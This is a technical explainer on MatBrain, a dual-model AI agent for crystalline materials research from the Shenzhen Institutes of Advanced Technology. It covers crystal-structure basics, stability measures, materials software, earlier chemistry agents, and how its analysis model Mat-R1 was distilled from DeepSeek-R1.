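# MatBrain, a two-model AI agent for materials research

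## Crystals, the software that models them, and AI agents

MatBrain is an AI agent for research on crystalline materials. It consists of two language models that plan research and run scientific software to carry it out. Mat-R1 interprets results and decides what the research needs next, while Mat-T1 operates the databases and simulation programs. The Materials Artificial Intelligence Center of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built MatBrain, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work on 10 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese researchers unveil lightweight dual-model AI agent for materials research* (2026). The technical details here come from the team's April 2026 preprint, *A collaborative agent with two lightweight synergistic models* by Shi, Li and colleagues.

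### Crystal structures and the CIF

A crystal is a small arrangement of atoms, called the unit cell, repeated in all three directions. *MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2023) describes the unit cell by three things: the elements it contains, the position of each atom, and the lattice, meaning the lengths and angles of the cell's edges. A chemical formula alone does not identify a crystal. Diamond and graphite, for example, are both pure carbon and differ only in how their atoms are arranged.

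Researchers store unit cells in crystallographic information files, or CIFs, a plain-text format that the International Union of Crystallography maintains. A CIF for caesium chloride, cut down to the essentials, looks like this:

```
data_CsCl
_symmetry_space_group_name_H-M   'P m -3 m'
_cell_length_a      4.12
_cell_length_b      4.12
_cell_length_c      4.12
_cell_angle_alpha   90
_cell_angle_beta    90
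_cell_angle_gamma   90
loop_
_atom_site_label
_atom_site_fract_x
_atom_site_fract_y
_atom_site_fract_z
Cs   0.0   0.0   0.0
Cl   0.5   0.5   0.5
```

The second line gives the space group, a code for the crystal's symmetry. The next six describe a cube with edges of 4.12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The last two lines place a caesium atom at the cube's corner and a chlorine atom at its centre, giving their positions as fractions of the edge length.

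Software that writes CIFs has to avoid two kinds of error. If a line loses its underscore, a program may fail to read the file. The second kind is harder to catch. If the three values of 0.5 become 0.05, a program can still read the file, but it now describes a crystal that cannot exist, because the chlorine sits 0.36 ångströms from the caesium, about half the length of the bond in a hydrogen molecule.

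### Stability, band gap and Fermi level

Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. A negative value means that the reaction releases energy. The Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures and properties, gives barium titanate (BaTiO₃) as an example in its guide *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*. The calculation starts from the energy of the compound, subtracts the energies of one barium, one titanium and three oxygen atoms in their pure elements, and divides by the five atoms in the formula:

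ΔE_f = (E(BaTiO₃) − μ(Ba) − μ(Ti) − 3μ(O)) / 5

Here E is the compound's total energy and each μ is the energy per atom of a pure element. The usual units are electronvolts (eV) or millielectronvolts (meV, thousandths of an eV) per atom.

A negative formation energy shows only that a compound will not fall apart into its elements. It may still fall apart into other compounds. Bartel examined 85,014 entries from the Materials Project in *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids* and found that about 55% were unstable despite having a negative formation energy.

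Energy above hull addresses this problem by measuring the gap between a compound's energy and that of the most stable mixture of competing phases with the same overall composition. A value of zero means the compound is stable. In an invented example, elements A and X form one known stable compound, AX, with a formation energy of −0.90 eV per atom. A proposed compound, A₂X, has a calculated formation energy of −0.55 eV per atom. Its three atoms could instead separate into one atom of pure A, whose formation energy is zero, and one two-atom unit of AX. That mixture has a total energy of 2 × (−0.90) = −1.80 eV, or −0.60 eV per atom, so the energy above hull of A₂X is 0.05 eV (50 meV) per atom. If the calculated value for A₂X were −0.65 eV per atom, it would be more stable than the mixture and its energy above hull would be zero.

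The "hull", short for convex hull, is a line on a graph of formation energy against composition. It bulges downward and runs along the bottom of all the points, and its corners are the stable phases. A compound's energy above hull is its height above that line.

The Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms* treats a height above the hull of more than 200 meV per atom as very large, but warns that the ceiling differs a lot between chemistries and that the calculations are precise only to several meV. Zeni and colleagues counted materials as "stable" up to 100 meV. The invented A₂X would remain a candidate by either standard. That is reasonable, since chemists have made many thousands of materials that calculations place above the hull. Temperature is part of the reason, because the standard calculation applies at absolute zero, a limitation that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) call the "zero-Kelvin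 curse" in *MatterSim*.

The answer also depends on which competing structures the researcher includes. Zeni and colleagues computed the energies of 1,024 structures from their generator. Of these, 13% fell below the Materials Project's hull, but only 3% fell below a hull built from a larger pool of databases, which contained more competing structures.

Two other properties, the band gap and the Fermi level, describe a material's electrons. Electrons in a solid can have only certain energies, and the band gap is the range between the highest energies they fill and the lowest empty ones. Metals have no gap, silicon has one of about 1.1 eV, and insulators have much larger ones. The gap's size largely determines which colours of light a material absorbs and how well it conducts. The Fermi level is the energy up to which electrons fill the available energies at absolute zero. In a material with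 a gap, it lies in the gap. Its value depends on where a calculation sets the zero of energy, so Fermi levels from different programs cannot be compared directly.

### Four kinds of software

A materials researcher typically combines databases, structure generators, fast predictive models and quantum-mechanical programs. The table lists those that matter most for MatBrain.

| Kind | Program | What goes in | What comes out |
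|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Materials Project, OQMD | A formula, a set of elements or an identifier | Stored structures with computed properties |
| Database | ICSD | The same | Published structures, mostly from experiments |
| Structure generator | MatterGen | Nothing, or a target such as a set of elements, a symmetry or a band gap | New structures |
| Structure generator | CrystaLLM | The contents of the unit cell, with or without a space group | The text of a CIF |
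| Property predictor | MEGNet | A structure | A single property, such as formation energy or band gap |
| Interatomic potential | CHGNet | A structure | Energy, forces, stress and magnetic moments |
| Potential or predictor | M3GNet | A structure | Energy, forces and stress, or a single property, depending on the version |
| Interatomic potential | MatterSim | A structure | Energy, forces and stress |
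| DFT program | VASP | A structure and settings for the calculation | Energy, forces and electronic structure, including band gap and Fermi level |

Most of the numbers in this software derive from density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing a material's energy and electronic structure. A DFT program such as VASP calculates how electrons are distributed around a given set of atoms, then uses that distribution to calculate the energy. The method is approximate. Bartel describes a comparison with measured formation energies for 252 two-element solids, in which a common form of DFT had an error of 250 meV per atom. Fitted corrections to the energies of the elements reduced this to 54 meV per atom. The errors partly cancel when the calculation compares similar materials. For 135 reactions that combine simple oxides into more complex ones, the average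 error was 24 meV per atom. This cancellation helps when calculating energy above hull, which often compares compounds with other compounds.

DFT is also slow. *MatterSim-MT* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding the pressures at which a two-element compound is stable takes months by experiment or conventional calculation, but minutes with its fast model.

Databases let researchers reuse calculations instead of repeating them. The Materials Project held DFT results for about 146,000 inorganic materials when *CHGNet* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) drew on it. The Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) also holds DFT results. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) mainly records structures determined by experiment.

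An interatomic potential is a fast substitute for DFT. Given the positions of the atoms, it estimates their energy and the force on each one. A program can use these forces to shift the atoms step by step into a low-energy arrangement (relaxation) or to follow their motion over time (molecular dynamics). Most recent potentials are neural networks that represent a crystal as a graph. Ko, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design in *Materials Graph Library (MatGL), an open-source graph deep learning library*. Atoms are the nodes, bonds to nearby atoms are the connections, and the network repeatedly updates its description of each atom from those of its neighbours before it computes a result. Their library contains three of the models in the table. MEGNet predicts properties directly, CHGNet serves only as a potential, and M3GNet can do either.

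Developers train these models on DFT results. CHGNet was trained on about 1.58 million atomic configurations from the Materials Project, and its energies for materials held back from training differed from DFT by 30 meV per atom on average. That is impressive for a network with only about 400,000 adjustable numbers, but an error of that size could move the invented A₂X more than halfway to the hull. Microsoft's MatterSim was trained on a wider range of conditions, with temperatures up to 5,000 kelvin and pressures up to 1,000 gigapascals. Its successor MatterSim-MT, which appeared a month after the MatBrain preprint, was trained on more than 35 million DFT-labelled structures and also predicts electrical and magnetic properties. Microsoft's *Advancing AI for materials with MatterSim* reports that such potentials are orders of magnitude faster than quantum-mechanical simulation. However, a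 potential trained on DFT inherits DFT's errors and adds some of its own.

Structure generators propose crystals that may not be in any database. MatterGen uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Its developers scrambled the elements, atomic positions and lattices of 607,684 known structures and trained a network to reverse the scrambling. To generate a new crystal, the network starts from a random arrangement and refines it in small steps. Further training on labelled examples lets a user ask for a particular property, such as a band gap of 3 eV. Asking for a property makes it more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the output still needs checking.

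A researcher deciding whether a new compound is worth making might generate candidate structures with MatterGen, relax them with CHGNet, download the competing compounds from the Materials Project, compute the hull with the Python library pymatgen, and run VASP on the remaining candidates. Each program has its own inputs and settings, and some mistakes are easy to miss. Bartel stresses that every energy in a hull must come from the same procedure or from procedures known to be compatible. The Materials Project uses two slightly different forms of DFT, depending on the elements present, and must adjust the energies before comparing them. Shi and colleagues identify this manual work of connecting theory and tools as the bottleneck that MatBrain should remove. They wrapped many of these programs in a common format, under the name Mat-MCP, so that Mat-T1 could call them.

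### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). CrystaLLM is an unusually simple case because it handles only CIFs. *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales* (2026) divides CrystaLLM's tokens into CIF tags, atom symbols, numbers and punctuation. A user supplies the first line, which gives the contents of the unit cell. The program then draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the file and repeats until the file is complete.

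Antunes, Butler and Grau-Crespo (2023) trained CrystaLLM on about 2.2 million CIFs in *Crystal Structure Generation with Autoregressive Large Language Modeling*. Given only the cell contents, the smaller of their two models wrote a valid file for 93.8% of the compounds in a large test set. Reproducing the real structure appears to be much harder. The larger model did so for 37.9% of 58 structures from recent literature that were absent from the training data, with 100 attempts at each.

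Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. CrystaLLM's two versions have 25 million and 200 million of them, while Mat-T1 has 14 billion and Mat-R1 has 30 billion. Both MatBrain models are small beside DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 671 billion. Mat-R1 is a mixture of experts, which means that parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Processing a token therefore takes less computation than the total number of parameters would suggest, though the computer still has to keep all of them in memory.

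A general language model first learns to predict text of all kinds, and developers then adapt it. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on example questions with written answers, so that it learns to give similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a scoring rule rates them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This method doesn't require written answers, but the model improves at what the rule measures, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Mat-R1 comes from supervised fine-tuning and Mat-T1 from reinforcement learning.

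An agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software, taking an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action. In *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace how their field has moved towards such systems from models that each did one fixed task, such as predicting a property. In their view, the obstacle to autonomous discovery is now the lack of a framework that connects models to one another and to experimental results, rather than a shortage of powerful models.

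The actions are mostly tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names a program and its inputs, for example a request to the Materials Project for every compound of caesium and chlorine. Ordinary software, not the model, reads the call, runs the program and adds the output to the model's next input. If the call contains a misspelt name or a malformed CIF, the program returns an error or, worse, a plausible result for a different query from the one intended.

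The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, is an open standard for describing tools and exchanging calls and results. It lets developers write one connection to a program that many AI applications can use, instead of a separate connection for each application. The Materials Project now offers an MCP server that lets agents search its documentation.

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a common way to turn an existing model into an agent without further training. The prompt instructs the model to write out its reasoning, make a tool call, read the result and repeat until it can answer. A single model has to choose the programs, fill in their inputs and judge whether the results make physical sense. In MatBrain, Mat-T1 chooses the programs and fills in their inputs, while Mat-R1 judges the results.

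## Earlier materials agents and the Shenzhen team, to early 2026

### The first chemistry agents

The first version of *ChemCrow*, an agent that plans chemical work and can carry some of it out, brought ReAct to chemistry in April 2023. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, a prompt that listed 18 tools with each one's purpose and expected input, and did not train a language model of their own. The tools included literature search, programs that look up or predict molecular properties, safety checks, and a connection to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic synthesis platform. GPT-4 then worked through the ReAct loop, calling tools until it could answer.

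ChemCrow planned and ran the synthesis of an insect repellent and three known catalysts this way. When RoboRXN rejected a procedure, for example because it called for too little solvent, ChemCrow revised it until the platform accepted it. ChemCrow also helped chemists find a new light-absorbing molecule. They wanted its absorption to peak at 369 nanometres, but the molecule ChemCrow suggested peaked at 336.

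Bran and colleagues then compared ChemCrow with plain GPT-4 on 14 tasks. Four expert chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow's answers, mainly because the chemistry was more often right. They rated the quality of reasoning about the same, which makes sense because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both cases and the tools only supplied facts it lacked. A language model that graded the same answers scored plain GPT-4 higher, though its answers were often fluent but wrong.

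Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, also ran on prompted GPT-4. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, gave a central "Planner" four commands: search the web, run Python code, consult documentation and run an experiment. A separate language model handled the web searches, an early and modest division of labour. The researchers asked Coscientist to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. It looked up the conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The program failed at first because it misnamed a function of the robot's heater–shaker, which came out after OpenAI had collected GPT-4's training data. Coscientist consulted the documentation and corrected the name. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.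 Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction.

### Managers and specialists

Materials simulation puts more strain on this design. Every tool call adds to the text the model must read, and VASP alone can produce more output than a language model can take in. In *VASPilot*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor performance of single agents on long tasks to this build-up. Their system has a manager agent and three specialists: one finds crystal structures, one runs VASP and one checks the results. Each specialist has its own tools and history. All four agents use the same general model, DeepSeek-V3, with different prompts, and call their tools through MCP. The tools store bulky output in a database and return only a reference number or a short summary with values such as the total energy, band gap and Fermi level.

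In one demonstration, VASPilot calculated the electronic structure of molybdenum disulfide. When VASP stopped with an error about the crystal's symmetry, the agent adjusted a tolerance setting and reran the calculation. It also compared the band gaps of four related compounds without a worked example in its prompt. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that VASPilot completed every task they set, but they tested only a handful of cases and gave no success rate over repeated runs. The checking was also fairly light. In the molybdenum disulfide example, the checking agent confirmed that the calculation was intact and that the plot existed, but not that the plot made physical sense.

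ChatMat, from the University of Science and Technology of China, has a manager and four specialists, all prompted versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the published tests. Its most interesting feature is the way it chooses between DFT and a fast interatomic potential. Lv, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMat*, run a structure through several versions of the potential and measure how much they disagree about the force on each atom:

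ε = maxᵢ √⟨|Fᵢ − ⟨Fᵢ⟩|²⟩

Here Fᵢ is the predicted force on atom i, the angle brackets mean an average over the versions, and the maximum selects the atom on which the versions disagree most. ChatMat uses the potential if ε is below 1.1 times the potential's typical force error in training, and otherwise runs DFT. The idea is that the versions tend to agree on structures like those in their training data and diverge on unfamiliar ones.

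Lv and colleagues tested ChatMat on four kinds of task, with 100 requests for each and three runs, and report success rates of 91% to 96%. In a separate comparison on 100 requests, a version with only the fast potential succeeded on 48%, a version with only DFT on 88%, and the full system on 95%. The full system also needed fewer DFT calculations, 0.35 per request instead of 1.15. All of the DFT-only version's failures came from calculations that did not converge, ran out of time or hit file errors. The full system's advantage over the DFT-only version therefore seems to come mostly from avoiding calculations that fail, rather than from better planning by GPT-4o.

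*Masgent* (Liu, Yang and Zhong, 2026) uses a single agent instead of splitting the work. The agent runs on a general model of the user's choice, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and several other companies. Each tool has strictly defined inputs, so ordinary software can reject a missing or impossible value before anything runs. Masgent prepared the files for a standard series of VASP calculations in under 30 seconds, a job that takes a graduate student without scripts one to three hours. For six simple materials, calculations from these files gave energies within 0.05 eV per atom of the Materials Project's values.

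Masgent can run fast potentials such as CHGNet and MatterSim, but it only prepares VASP jobs and leaves the user to run them. The user also makes the choices that require physical judgement, such as which form of DFT suits a material. Its developers list a language model trained on materials science among their next steps.

### Connecting a language model to crystal structures

Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did train a small part of their system, *MatterChat*. MatterChat isn't an agent in the sense used here, because it makes no tool calls. A user supplies a crystal structure and asks questions about it in ordinary language. The system connects CHGNet to Mistral 7B, an open general-purpose language model, without changing either network. CHGNet turns each atom and its surroundings into a list of numbers. A trained "bridge" network condenses these lists into 32 vectors, which Mistral receives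 together with the words of the question. Berkeley Lab, where most of the team works, compares the bridge to an adapter between two finished machines. This design lets the developers replace either model later.

The developers used 142,899 structures from the Materials Project, nine-tenths of them for training. They also tried a simpler approach, lightly fine-tuning Mistral to read each structure as the plain text of a CIF. The table compares the two approaches on the held-out structures.

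| Task | Mistral reading CIF text | MatterChat |
|---|---|---|
| Formation energy, typical error (eV per atom) | 1.81 | 0.15 |
| Energy above hull, typical error (eV per atom) | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Type of magnetic order, accuracy | 42% | 86% |
| Metal or not, accuracy | 69% | 87% |

The first column matters for MatBrain because Mat-R1 also reads crystals as text. A language model that reads crystals this way appears to need much heavier training, or outside software to supply the numbers, and MatBrain relies on both. MatterChat's predictions are still rough, with a typical error in energy above hull of 105 meV per atom, slightly larger than the 100 meV cutoff that MatterGen's developers used to call a material stable. MatterChat also can't propose new structures, and Tang and colleagues suspect that its reasoning about materials is limited because they didn't train Mistral further.

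### The Shenzhen center and MARS

Yu Xuefeng leads the group that built MatBrain. The group belongs to the Materials Artificial Intelligence Center, which SIAT lists as one of three research units in its institute for advanced materials science and engineering. By August 2025, the center was recruiting postdoctoral researchers for Yu's team.

The center's background is in making materials as much as in software. Its home page at SIAT features ultrathin crystals of perovskite, a large family of materials that share one basic arrangement of atoms, for use in X-ray detectors. It also features perovskite microcapsules, tiny shells that enclose another substance, for encrypting information, and press coverage of a black-phosphorus battery anode meant to let electric cars charge in 15 minutes. By September 2025, the page's list of the center's technologies also included an AI laboratory for creating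 materials, as well as materials models and agents.

The team's first widely reported agent system was MARS ("multi-agent and robot system"), which the journal *Matter* published on 21 January 2026. According to SIAT's *Knowledge-Driven Autonomous Materials Research via Collaborative Multi-Agent and Robotic System* (2026), it coordinates 19 language-model agents and 16 specialised tools, and can make materials as well as design them. Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry, *MARS*, lists GPT-4o as the underlying model. The agents exchange messages through Microsoft's open-source AutoGen framework. Yu's group worked with researchers at City University of Hong Kong, the National University of Singapore and Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and released the code.

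The 19 agents form five groups, modelled on the staff of a laboratory:

- **Orchestrator:** receives the user's request, divides it into smaller tasks, sends them to an administrator agent in each of the other groups and collects the results.
- **Scientist:** reviews the literature and proposes a design.
- **Engineer:** turns the proposal into instructions that machines can follow. One agent writes a structured description of the experiment, another writes the code, and a third reviews the code for safety.
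- **Executor:** controls a robotic workstation and a mobile robot, which make the material and measure it.
- **Analyst:** interprets the measurements and suggests changes, which go back to the Orchestrator for the next round.

The Scientist group in MARS supplements GPT-4o's memory with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a custom knowledge base for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The software searches partly by following links between related facts. The team aimed to reduce hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. The generated code runs in isolated containers, so a faulty program can't damage the rest of the computer system.

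Yu's group tested the full loop on perovskite nanocrystals, particles a few billionths of a metre across. MARS proposed a recipe, the robots made and measured the crystals, and the Analyst group used the results to adjust the recipe. SIAT reports that the system optimised the synthesis within 10 rounds. That is a small number, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many a skilled chemist or a standard optimisation program would have needed from the same starting point.

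A second task was to design a perovskite composite that stays stable in water, which destroys many perovskites used to emit light. MARS took 3.5 hours to produce a "core-shell-corona" design, a particle surrounded by two layers, inspired by the structure of cell membranes. Scripps AI Enablement compares this with four to six months by the conventional route and reports a speed-up of about 60-fold. These figures are inconsistent, since 60 times 3.5 hours is 210 hours, about five working weeks. The comparison is also doubtful because it sets hours of running time against months on a research group's calendar, which usually include waiting, other work and failed attempts.

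The team also applied MARS to microcapsules. Luo (2026), in *“AI科学家团队”加速新材料创制*, an article for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the system cut development time from four months to four hours. Luo counts 16 robots, apparently misreading the 16 tools in SIAT's account. The institute transferred the core patents to a company in Wuhan, and the two run a pilot production line for microcapsules. According to Luo, they have used MARS to develop manufacturing processes for several products, including fire-extinguishing microcapsules, and some products are already on sale.

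MARS divided the work much more finely than MatBrain later would, among 19 agents that all ran on one general model. An "engineer" and an "analyst" differed in their instructions, their tools and the information they received. For MatBrain, the team trained a separate network for each role.

### The case for two small models

In the MatBrain preprint, which followed MARS by three months, Shi and colleagues describe two weaknesses of general language models in materials research. The models reason poorly about three-dimensional geometry and quantum effects, such as the symmetry of a lattice or the energies available to its electrons. They also struggle with the exact syntax needed for a long series of tool calls. Developers have tried to make up for the weak reasoning with ever larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1. In the team's view, training and running these models costs so much that only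 a few well-funded institutions can afford it, and the expense also hinders real-time, interactive work.

Earlier systems support some parts of this diagnosis better than others. MatterChat's comparison supports the point about geometry, at least for a small model with light training. Cost and control are also real concerns, since a laboratory can't run GPT-4o on its own computers. The evidence on tools is weaker, because ChatMat's success rates and VASPilot's recovery from the symmetry error suggest that large general models could already operate scientific software quite well when developers had prepared the tools and prompts carefully. The case for training a dedicated tool-using model is therefore stronger for small models than for large ones.

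A small model can run locally, but Shi and colleagues argue that a single one can't both analyse crystals and plan tool calls well. Analysis requires settling on one answer, while planning requires the freedom to explore different routes. They say a small model that has to do both tends to lose its flexibility or start inventing facts.

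## Training the model that analyses

Shi and colleagues trained Mat-R1 only for analysis. They used distillation, in which a large model (the teacher) generates answers and a smaller one (the student) learns to reproduce them. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, generated the answers once, so a laboratory that uses Mat-R1 doesn't have to pay to run the larger model.

### From databases and articles to 252,000 questions

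Most information about how to make a material and what to use it for is in journal articles, not databases, so the team linked the two. They downloaded CIFs and property records from the Materials Project, OQMD and ICSD, then used each entry's digital object identifier (DOI) to fetch the original article. After software removed damaged files, each material had a matching CIF, property record and article.

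The team used MinerU to convert the articles from PDF to plain text, then split the text into passages. Three language models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) sorted the passages into structure, properties, synthesis and applications by majority vote. If each model misfiled 10% of passages and their mistakes were independent, a wrong majority would occur less than 3% of the time. Language models often make the same mistakes, though, so the real benefit is probably smaller. With four categories, the three models can also give three different answers, and Shi and colleagues don't say how they settled those cases. The team used LangExtract to pick out the text about synthesis and applications.

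The team turned the passages into training examples in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a question based on a passage.
2. DeepSeek-R1 received the question and the passage, and wrote a reasoned answer.
3. Experts checked a random sample for factual and logical errors, and the team revised the prompts in response.
4. DeepSeek-R1 scored every entry from 0 to 5 for factual accuracy and consistency, and the team kept only those that scored above 4.

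The result was Mat-252K-SFT, a set of 252,000 question-and-answer pairs. The team used 250,000 for training and held back 2,000 for testing. Liu et al., in *Mat-Instructions*, had already fine-tuned the open model LLaMA on a large set of instructions about inorganic materials. The Shenzhen team added links between articles and the matching crystal structures.

These four steps turn passages into questions, but the held-out questions also include tasks such as writing a CIF and predicting a formation energy. Some pairs must therefore come from the database files, and the preprint's main text doesn't explain how the team wrote them. The correct answer to such a question is a stored structure or number, so DeepSeek-R1 has fewer chances to make a mistake.

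How well the 2,000 test questions measure the student's ability depends on how the team separated them from the rest. One article can produce many questions, and one compound can appear in several articles and databases. The training set could therefore include a compound's band gap while the test set includes its formation energy. Putting all the questions about a compound on the same side of the split would prevent this. Shi and colleagues call the split "stratified", which usually means that both parts contain a similar mix of question types. They don't say whether they also split the questions by compound or article, so good test results could partly reflect memorisation.

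### Choosing a model to train

The team compared candidate models partly by their loss, the quantity that this kind of training reduces. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Shi and colleagues measured each candidate's loss on the same training text before any fine-tuning, on the theory that a model which already predicts materials text fairly well will learn the subject more easily. This comparison is fairest between models that divide text into tokens in the same way, because longer tokens are harder to predict.

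The team also looked up results on two public benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard expert questions). They chose two models from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. Qwen3-30B-A3B became Mat-R1 because of its stronger reasoning, and the lighter Qwen3-14B became Mat-T1.

The table compares the two models as they were before Alibaba trained them to follow instructions. The benchmark scores come from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and the larger model's exact parameter counts come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

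| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in total | 14 billion | 30.5 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 14 billion | 3.3 billion |
| GPQA (science) | 39.9% | 43.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 62.0% | 59.0% |

At this stage, the larger model's advantage in science was small, and it was slightly worse at mathematics. Its more striking advantage is that it needs roughly a quarter of the computation Qwen3-14B does to produce a token, because the routing component sends each token through only eight of the 128 experts in each of its 48 layers. At two bytes per parameter, however, the larger model occupies about 61 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one about 28. Mat-R1 therefore uses less computation per token than MatBrain's other model but is harder to fit on a small computer.

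### Fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues adjusted all of the model's parameters, instead of using a method that changes only a small part of them and needs less computing power. To preserve the model's general reasoning, they mixed the materials questions with 173,000 worked examples from several sciences, taken from a public collection called Mixture-of-Thoughts. These worked examples made up about two-fifths of the training examples. The team also added examples in which the model introduces itself as a materials expert.

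The model was trained on the mixture twice, using a single server with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. The training software packed short examples into sequences of up to 16,384 tokens and updated the parameters after every 16 sequences. The size of the updates rose over the first 5% of training and then shrank to a twentieth of its peak. A small penalty kept the routing component from sending most tokens to a few experts and leaving the others almost untrained.

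During training, the loss fell from about 1.0 to 0.5, which means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 61%. The loss fell in the same way on examples kept out of training, so the model had become much better at predicting what DeepSeek-R1 would write about materials, rather than simply memorising its training text.

The fall in loss is weak evidence for Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the model became significantly better in the field. Loss counts every token equally, and many tokens are easy to predict. In a crystal file of 100 tokens, 90 might be tags and punctuation and 10 might be numbers. A model that gives each correct tag or punctuation mark a probability of 99%, and each correct number only 10%, has a loss of 0.24, less than half of Mat-R1's final value. Its chance of writing all ten numbers correctly is one in ten billion.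 Loss also falls when the student reproduces the teacher's mistakes.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), which studies a related method, also reports that changes in how closely a student model matched its teacher during training did not track its later performance. Tests with known answers are a better guide to what Mat-R1 learned.

### What a student can learn from DeepSeek-R1

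Distillation is a well-tested way to make small models reason better. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that they outperformed small models the company trained directly with reinforcement learning. For Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models, distillation gave better results than the company's full four-stage training and took a tenth of the GPU time.

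Much of the benefit seems to come from the teacher's written reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with a three-billion-parameter model that initially solved fewer than 1% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3%, while training on the reasoning of larger commercial models raised it to 52–55%. The advantage was much smaller on harder problems, where the model reached 11% with answers alone and 12–16% with reasoning.

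Science also requires facts, and distillation is less effective at supplying them. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on hundreds of thousands of DeepSeek-R1's answers in mathematics and science. They also tried adding relevant facts extracted from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to the prompt. The table gives the models' accuracy on GPQA.

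| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35% | 28% |
| Fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 41% | 39% |
| Original model, facts in the prompt | 47% | 44% |
| Fine-tuned, facts in the prompt | 54% | 55% |

Fine-tuning the model improved its results, supplying the facts improved them more, and doing both worked best. Some of the gain from supplying the facts may come from focusing the model on relevant information rather than from adding new information. Either way, the result supports MatBrain's division of work between two models.

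### The teacher's open book

According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the known limits of distillation include that a student that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to surpass it and risks picking up the teacher's particular flaws. These limits are a concern for Mat-R1 because Shi and colleagues chose its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, from the class of general models that they criticise for reasoning poorly about crystals. The source passages and database files offer a way around the first limit. With the passage in its prompt, DeepSeek-R1 could give answers that it could not have produced from memory, and Mat-R1 could learn from them.

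But the finished data set consists of questions and answers, so Mat-R1 apparently had to learn the answers without the passages. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews research on teachers that have information their students lack. It concludes that the extra information is safe if the student can work it out from what it will have when it is used, and harmful if the student can only memorise it. The review covers mathematics and a method in which a model acts as its own teacher, so it applies to Mat-R1 only by analogy. In materials research, a student can work out from general chemistry why a larger ion stretches a crystal's lattice, but not the temperature at which a particular group heated its samples.

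The type of information the teacher had also mattered in *DOPD* (2026). Students did worse when the teacher had the final answer than when it had no extra information. An outline of the steps, without the detailed working, raised their scores by 8 to 10 points.

Training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned can also teach it to guess. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of a small Qwen3 model on answers in which it had already learned none, half or all of the factual claims. They then asked each version for biographies of 500 people. The version trained only on claims it had already learned got 52% of its claims right, compared with about 39% for the other two. It also declined 214 of the requests for lack of knowledge, while the others declined 4 and 13.

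Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a model on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar facts. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell from 93% to 78%, and there was no such drop without the unfamiliar facts. The drop came mainly from new names that resembled existing ones, while random codes caused almost none. Chemical formulas closely resemble one another, so a materials model may be especially prone to this problem. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, largely prevented the drop but also stopped the model from learning new facts. Shi and colleagues trained all of Mat-R1's layers, which makes sense if they wanted it to learn new facts but increases the risk of losing old ones. They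 don't report testing its general knowledge before and after training.

Kaplan and colleagues used isolated facts, such as the capital of a country, which don't help a model predict other facts of the same kind. But materials data contain patterns. Compounds with similar elements and structures often have similar energies, so a model trained on thousands of examples can reasonably estimate the energy of a new compound. The risk for Mat-R1 is probably greatest with details of a single experiment, such as heating times and quantities, and smaller with properties that vary regularly across many materials.

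### DeepSeek-R1 as its own examiner

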